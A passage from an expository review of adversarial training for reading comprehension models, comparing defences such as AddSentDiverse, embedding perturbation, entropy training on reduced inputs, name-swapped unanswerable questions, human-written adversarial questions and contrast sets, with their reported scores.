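| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

The middle row shows how much each cue contributed. Moving the distractor to the start lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by almost 28 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another five. The model had therefore mainly learned where the distractor appears. In a separate test, Wang and Bansal trained a model with the distractor always at the start. That model had the opposite weakness, scoring 79.81 with distractors at the start and 60.22 with distractors at the end.

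The model trained with AddSentDiverse scored about the same on every version, so it must have learned something other than position or a list of fake answers. Wang and Bansal also gave the model information about which question words had a synonym or antonym in the passage. Without altered passages in the training data, this raised F1 under AddSent only from 42.45 to 44.60. When the training data included altered passages, it raised F1 from 76.95 to 78.91 and restored most of the small loss on ordinary SQuAD. Ordinary SQuAD apparently has too few misleading sentences for a model to learn how to use this information.

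About a third of the final model's errors under AddSent came from the distractor, and almost two-thirds were on questions it also got wrong without one. Every distractor in these tests came from AddSent's rules, which copy the question and swap a few words, so the results don't show how the model would handle AddAny's word sequences or a misleading sentence written by a person.

In a university course project from January 2026, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh trained ELECTRA-base on a mixture of 80% SQuAD and 20% AddSent examples. Its exact match on AddSent rose from 68.90% to 88.43%, and teaching it to distinguish names of the same type raised this to 89.89%. They tested no other attack, so the model may have learned the same cues as Jia and Liang's model.

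They also don't explain how they kept the AddSent training examples separate from the test examples. After the same training, the smaller ELECTRA model scored 66.57% on AddSent but only 62.85% on ordinary SQuAD, which is suspicious because adding a misleading sentence shouldn't make questions easier. If the training examples came from Jia and Liang's published data, they contained questions from SQuAD's development set. That could explain both this result and the rise in ELECTRA-base's score on ordinary SQuAD from 85.46% to 89.97%.

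### Small changes to word embeddings

Another form of adversarial training doesn't change any words, so it gives the model no typical distractor to memorise. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the word embeddings x. They then add a small step in the direction that increases the loss:

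x′ = x + ε × g / ‖g‖,

where ε sets the size of the step and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. The model trains on both x and x′.

Their best BERT model, which also used unanswerable questions as unlabelled data, improved from 91.4 to 92.4 F1 on SQuAD. Under AddSent it improved only from 61.0 to 63.5, and the researchers attribute that gain mostly to the model's better general performance. Training against tiny changes in the embeddings therefore did little against a whole added sentence. It helped more with unfamiliar vocabulary, since the gain on SQuAD 2.0 was 2.2 points for examples with the most rare words and 0.9 points for those with the fewest.

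### Teaching a model to be unsure about fragments

Feng and colleagues wanted their models to become less confident on meaningless fragments, such as the one-word question "did". They ran input reduction on every training example and collected the shortest fragments. They then continued training the model to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃)).

The first sum rewards a high probability for the correct answer y on each normal input x. The second rewards high entropy H on each fragment x̃, and λ sets its weight. Entropy is −Σ p log p over the possible answers. With three labels, it is about 0.20 if the model gives one label 96% and the others 2% each, and it peaks at 1.10 if all three are equally likely. The model therefore learns to spread its probability evenly over the answers when it sees a fragment.

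Feng and colleagues then ran input reduction again on the new models:

| Task | Accuracy on normal inputs | Average reduced length | People's score on reduced inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.41 → 78.03 | 2.27 → 4.97 words | 31.72 → 51.61 |
| SNLI | 85.71 → 85.72 | 1.50 → 2.20 words | 46.97 → 48.92 (average of three labels) |
| VQA | 61.61 → 61.54 | 2.30 → 2.87 words | 40.60 → 51.85 |

The question about Astor's money now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", which a person can still answer. Because the search ran again on each new model, the models couldn't succeed just by remembering the old fragments. But people still scored far lower on the reduced SQuAD questions than the 80.58 they had scored on the full ones. The improvement on SNLI was small.

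A model could also produce longer fragments by learning to be less confident on any short question. Feng and colleagues repeated the training with words deleted at random, down to the same lengths as the searched fragments, and the reduced lengths didn't increase at all. This makes the explanation less likely, because training on the random fragments should also have lowered the model's confidence on short questions.

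Random deletion may still be useful despite the failed control. Input reduction stops only when the model's top answer changes, so the control could have lowered the model's confidence without making the fragments longer. Hase and colleagues found that training on randomly shortened SNLI examples lowered confidence considerably, although they kept the correct labels instead of rewarding entropy.

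### Training on questions with changed names

Welbl and colleagues tried two defences against questions like the one about Robert Oppenheimer and Fort Caroline. Both add altered questions to the training data with "no answer" as the correct response. In data augmentation, the program replaces names at random. In adversarial training, it searches for replacements that succeed against the current version of the model. The total loss is

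L = L(original examples) + λ × L(altered examples).

The table shows the results for BERT on two datasets. The search tried up to 256 candidates per step for each question in its beam:

| Dataset and training | Successful attacks | F1 on answerable questions | Correct on unanswerable questions | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, ordinary | 54.7% | 77.1 | 76.0% | 76.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0, augmentation | 18.9% | 72.2 | 80.7% | 76.5 |
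| SQuAD 2.0, adversarial | 28.3% | 76.4 | 77.1% | 76.7 |
| NewsQA, ordinary | 37.3% | 53.1 | 61.6% | 54.8 |
| NewsQA, augmentation | 20.8% | 53.6 | 62.1% | 55.3 |
| NewsQA, adversarial | 29.1% | 50.4 | 67.1% | 53.9 |

On SQuAD 2.0, overall F1 was unchanged after augmentation, but the model lost 4.9 points on answerable questions and gained 4.7 on unanswerable ones. We would expect this pattern if the model had simply become more willing to abstain.

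That can't be the whole explanation. On NewsQA, augmentation nearly halved the attack's success rate without lowering performance on answerable questions. The attack also compares the model's probability for its old answer before and after the change. A general preference for abstaining would lower both probabilities, so it wouldn't necessarily make the attack fail.

Random replacements worked better than searched ones. Welbl and colleagues say only that this hints at overfitting to the attacks. One possible reason is that the search finds only replacements that currently fool the model, so it yields fewer examples as the model improves, while random replacement keeps supplying varied ones. The search may also favour altered questions whose original answer is still correct, since even a good model keeps its answer to those, and training would then penalise correct answers.

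Results with new names fit the first explanation. Welbl and colleagues repeated the attack with names that neither defence had used in training. It succeeded on 51.7% of questions with ordinary training, 20.7% with augmentation and 23.8% with adversarial training. Both defences still made the attack less successful, but the gap between them shrank from 9.4 points to 3.1, so part of augmentation's advantage may have come from the particular names used in training.

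A model could also do well on this test just by checking whether the name in the question appears in the passage. The replacement names came from a large collection, so most of them probably didn't appear there, and this check could reject nearly all the altered questions. It works for Robert Oppenheimer, but would fail if someone replaced the Broncos with the Panthers in a passage that mentions both teams.

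In their work on embeddings, Yang and colleagues swapped a name in the question for another from the same passage to generate some unanswerable questions that this rule can't solve. They added 4,000 of these to SQuAD 2.0's training data, along with 4,000 questions paired with the wrong passage. BERT's F1 rose from 81.9 to 84.4. They don't report how much each kind of question contributed.

### Tests without altered questions

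The most convincing evidence that a defence improves a model's reading comes from tests very different from the attack used in training. Welbl and colleagues augmented BERT's training data with changed names but no added sentences, and its F1 on AddSent passages rose from 66.0 to 70.3. On AddOneSent, F1 rose by 1.6 points but exact match by only 0.1.

They also ran an experiment on a shortcut that they had deliberately made available, using data from earlier work by Lewis and Fan. They trained BERT only on passages with a single possible answer of the right type, such as one number for a "How many" question. The model could answer these without reading the rest of the question. The test passages contained several possible answers, so this shortcut no longer worked. As a control, the researchers mixed the two kinds of passage and divided them again at random between training and testing:

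| Type of answer | F1, ordinary training | F1, with augmentation | F1 in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 63.1 | 66.6 | 78.1 |
| Date | 58.2 | 65.6 | 81.7 |
| Number | 48.0 | 58.9 | 80.5 |

The test questions had no changed names, so a model that had only learned to recognise the attack would not have improved on them. The improvement suggests that the unanswerable questions taught the model to use more of the question. But augmentation recovered only about a third of the loss on numbers and dates, and less than a quarter on people. Training data without the shortcut was far more effective, though researchers can't always get it.

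### Questions that people wrote to beat a model

People can vary an attack more than a program with fixed rules can. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) showed crowdworkers a SQuAD passage and asked them to write a question that a model would get wrong. The model answered immediately, and the worker won if the model's answer had an F1 of 40% or less. The researchers did this separately with BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, and collected 10,000 training questions against each. Workers beat BiDAF on 59.4% of attempts and RoBERTa on 44.0%.

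Some of these failures were specific to one trained copy of a model. By design, the original RoBERTa got every question written against it wrong. When Bartolo and colleagues trained new copies on the same data with different random settings, those copies averaged 26.7 F1 on these questions, compared with 5.9 for the original. Any gain from training on such questions should therefore be measured from 26.7.

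The researchers then trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from each source and measured its F1 on all of them. They also tested it on Natural Questions, a dataset that nobody built to defeat a model:

| Training questions | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 62.8 |
| Against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 66.9 |
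| Against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 63.6 |
| Against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 61.6 |

Training RoBERTa on questions written to fool BiDAF, a much weaker model, also helped it answer questions written to fool RoBERTa. It did almost as well on these as when it was trained on questions of the same kind. Training on the BiDAF questions also improved its performance on Natural Questions. These results suggest that the training did more than correct one model's quirks.

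Training on hard questions alone lowered RoBERTa's score on ordinary SQuAD by up to 10.7 points. Adding the full SQuAD training set removed this loss. RoBERTa then scored 86.5 on SQuAD and 45.9 on the questions written against it, compared with 86.3 and 26.7 when trained on SQuAD alone. When trained on all the data together, it scored 52.7 on those questions, below the human score of 73.7.

How well the approach works also depends on the model being trained. BiDAF could hardly learn from the questions written to beat it. After training on 10,000 of them, it scored 11.6 F1 on new ones, compared with 15.7 after training on the same number of SQuAD questions.

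### Contrast sets

Writing examples to beat a model can still tie a dataset to that model's weaknesses. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, therefore had experts edit test examples without consulting a model. The edits, such as replacing "shortest" with "longest" in a question, are small but usually change the right answer. An original example and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets every example in it right. Contrast sets are used to test models, not to train them.

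On DROP, the MTMSN model scored 79.9 F1 on the original questions and 54.2 on the edited ones, and it was consistent on 39.0% of the sets. Its F1 was especially low, at 47.3, on edits that changed the order of events. We don't know how much harder the DROP edits were for people, because Gardner and colleagues measured human scores on only four of their ten datasets, and not on DROP. On Quoref, another reading comprehension dataset, human scores fell from 95.2 to 88.4 and those of the model tested on it fell from 70.5 to 55.4, so roughly half of the model's drop may reflect harder questions.

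A contrast set would be a good test of the defence against changed names. An expert could swap the two teams in a passage about the Broncos and the Panthers, and a model that only checks whether a name occurs in the passage would fail. However, experts can't write every possible edit, and Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets can reveal a fault but can't confirm its absence. They kept contrast sets out of the training data because a model could learn new shortcuts from the way experts edit.

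### Training current language models

Researchers now train language models to ignore distractors and to abstain, and the same doubts apply. In Al Nazi and colleagues' work, labelling numbers as relevant or irrelevant helped models with Bengali word problems, but the tests covered only three kinds of distractor. Searching for other kinds would better show whether the models had learned to judge relevance or only to recognise those three.

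The main risk in training models to abstain is the trade-off in Welbl and colleagues' results. A gain on unanswerable questions, such as the one in *Abstain-R1*, is evidence of better reading only if the model still answers questions that have an answer.

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, the benefit of training carried over to new misleading correlations, unlike with Jia and Liang's retrained BiDAF, but the training lowered overall performance.
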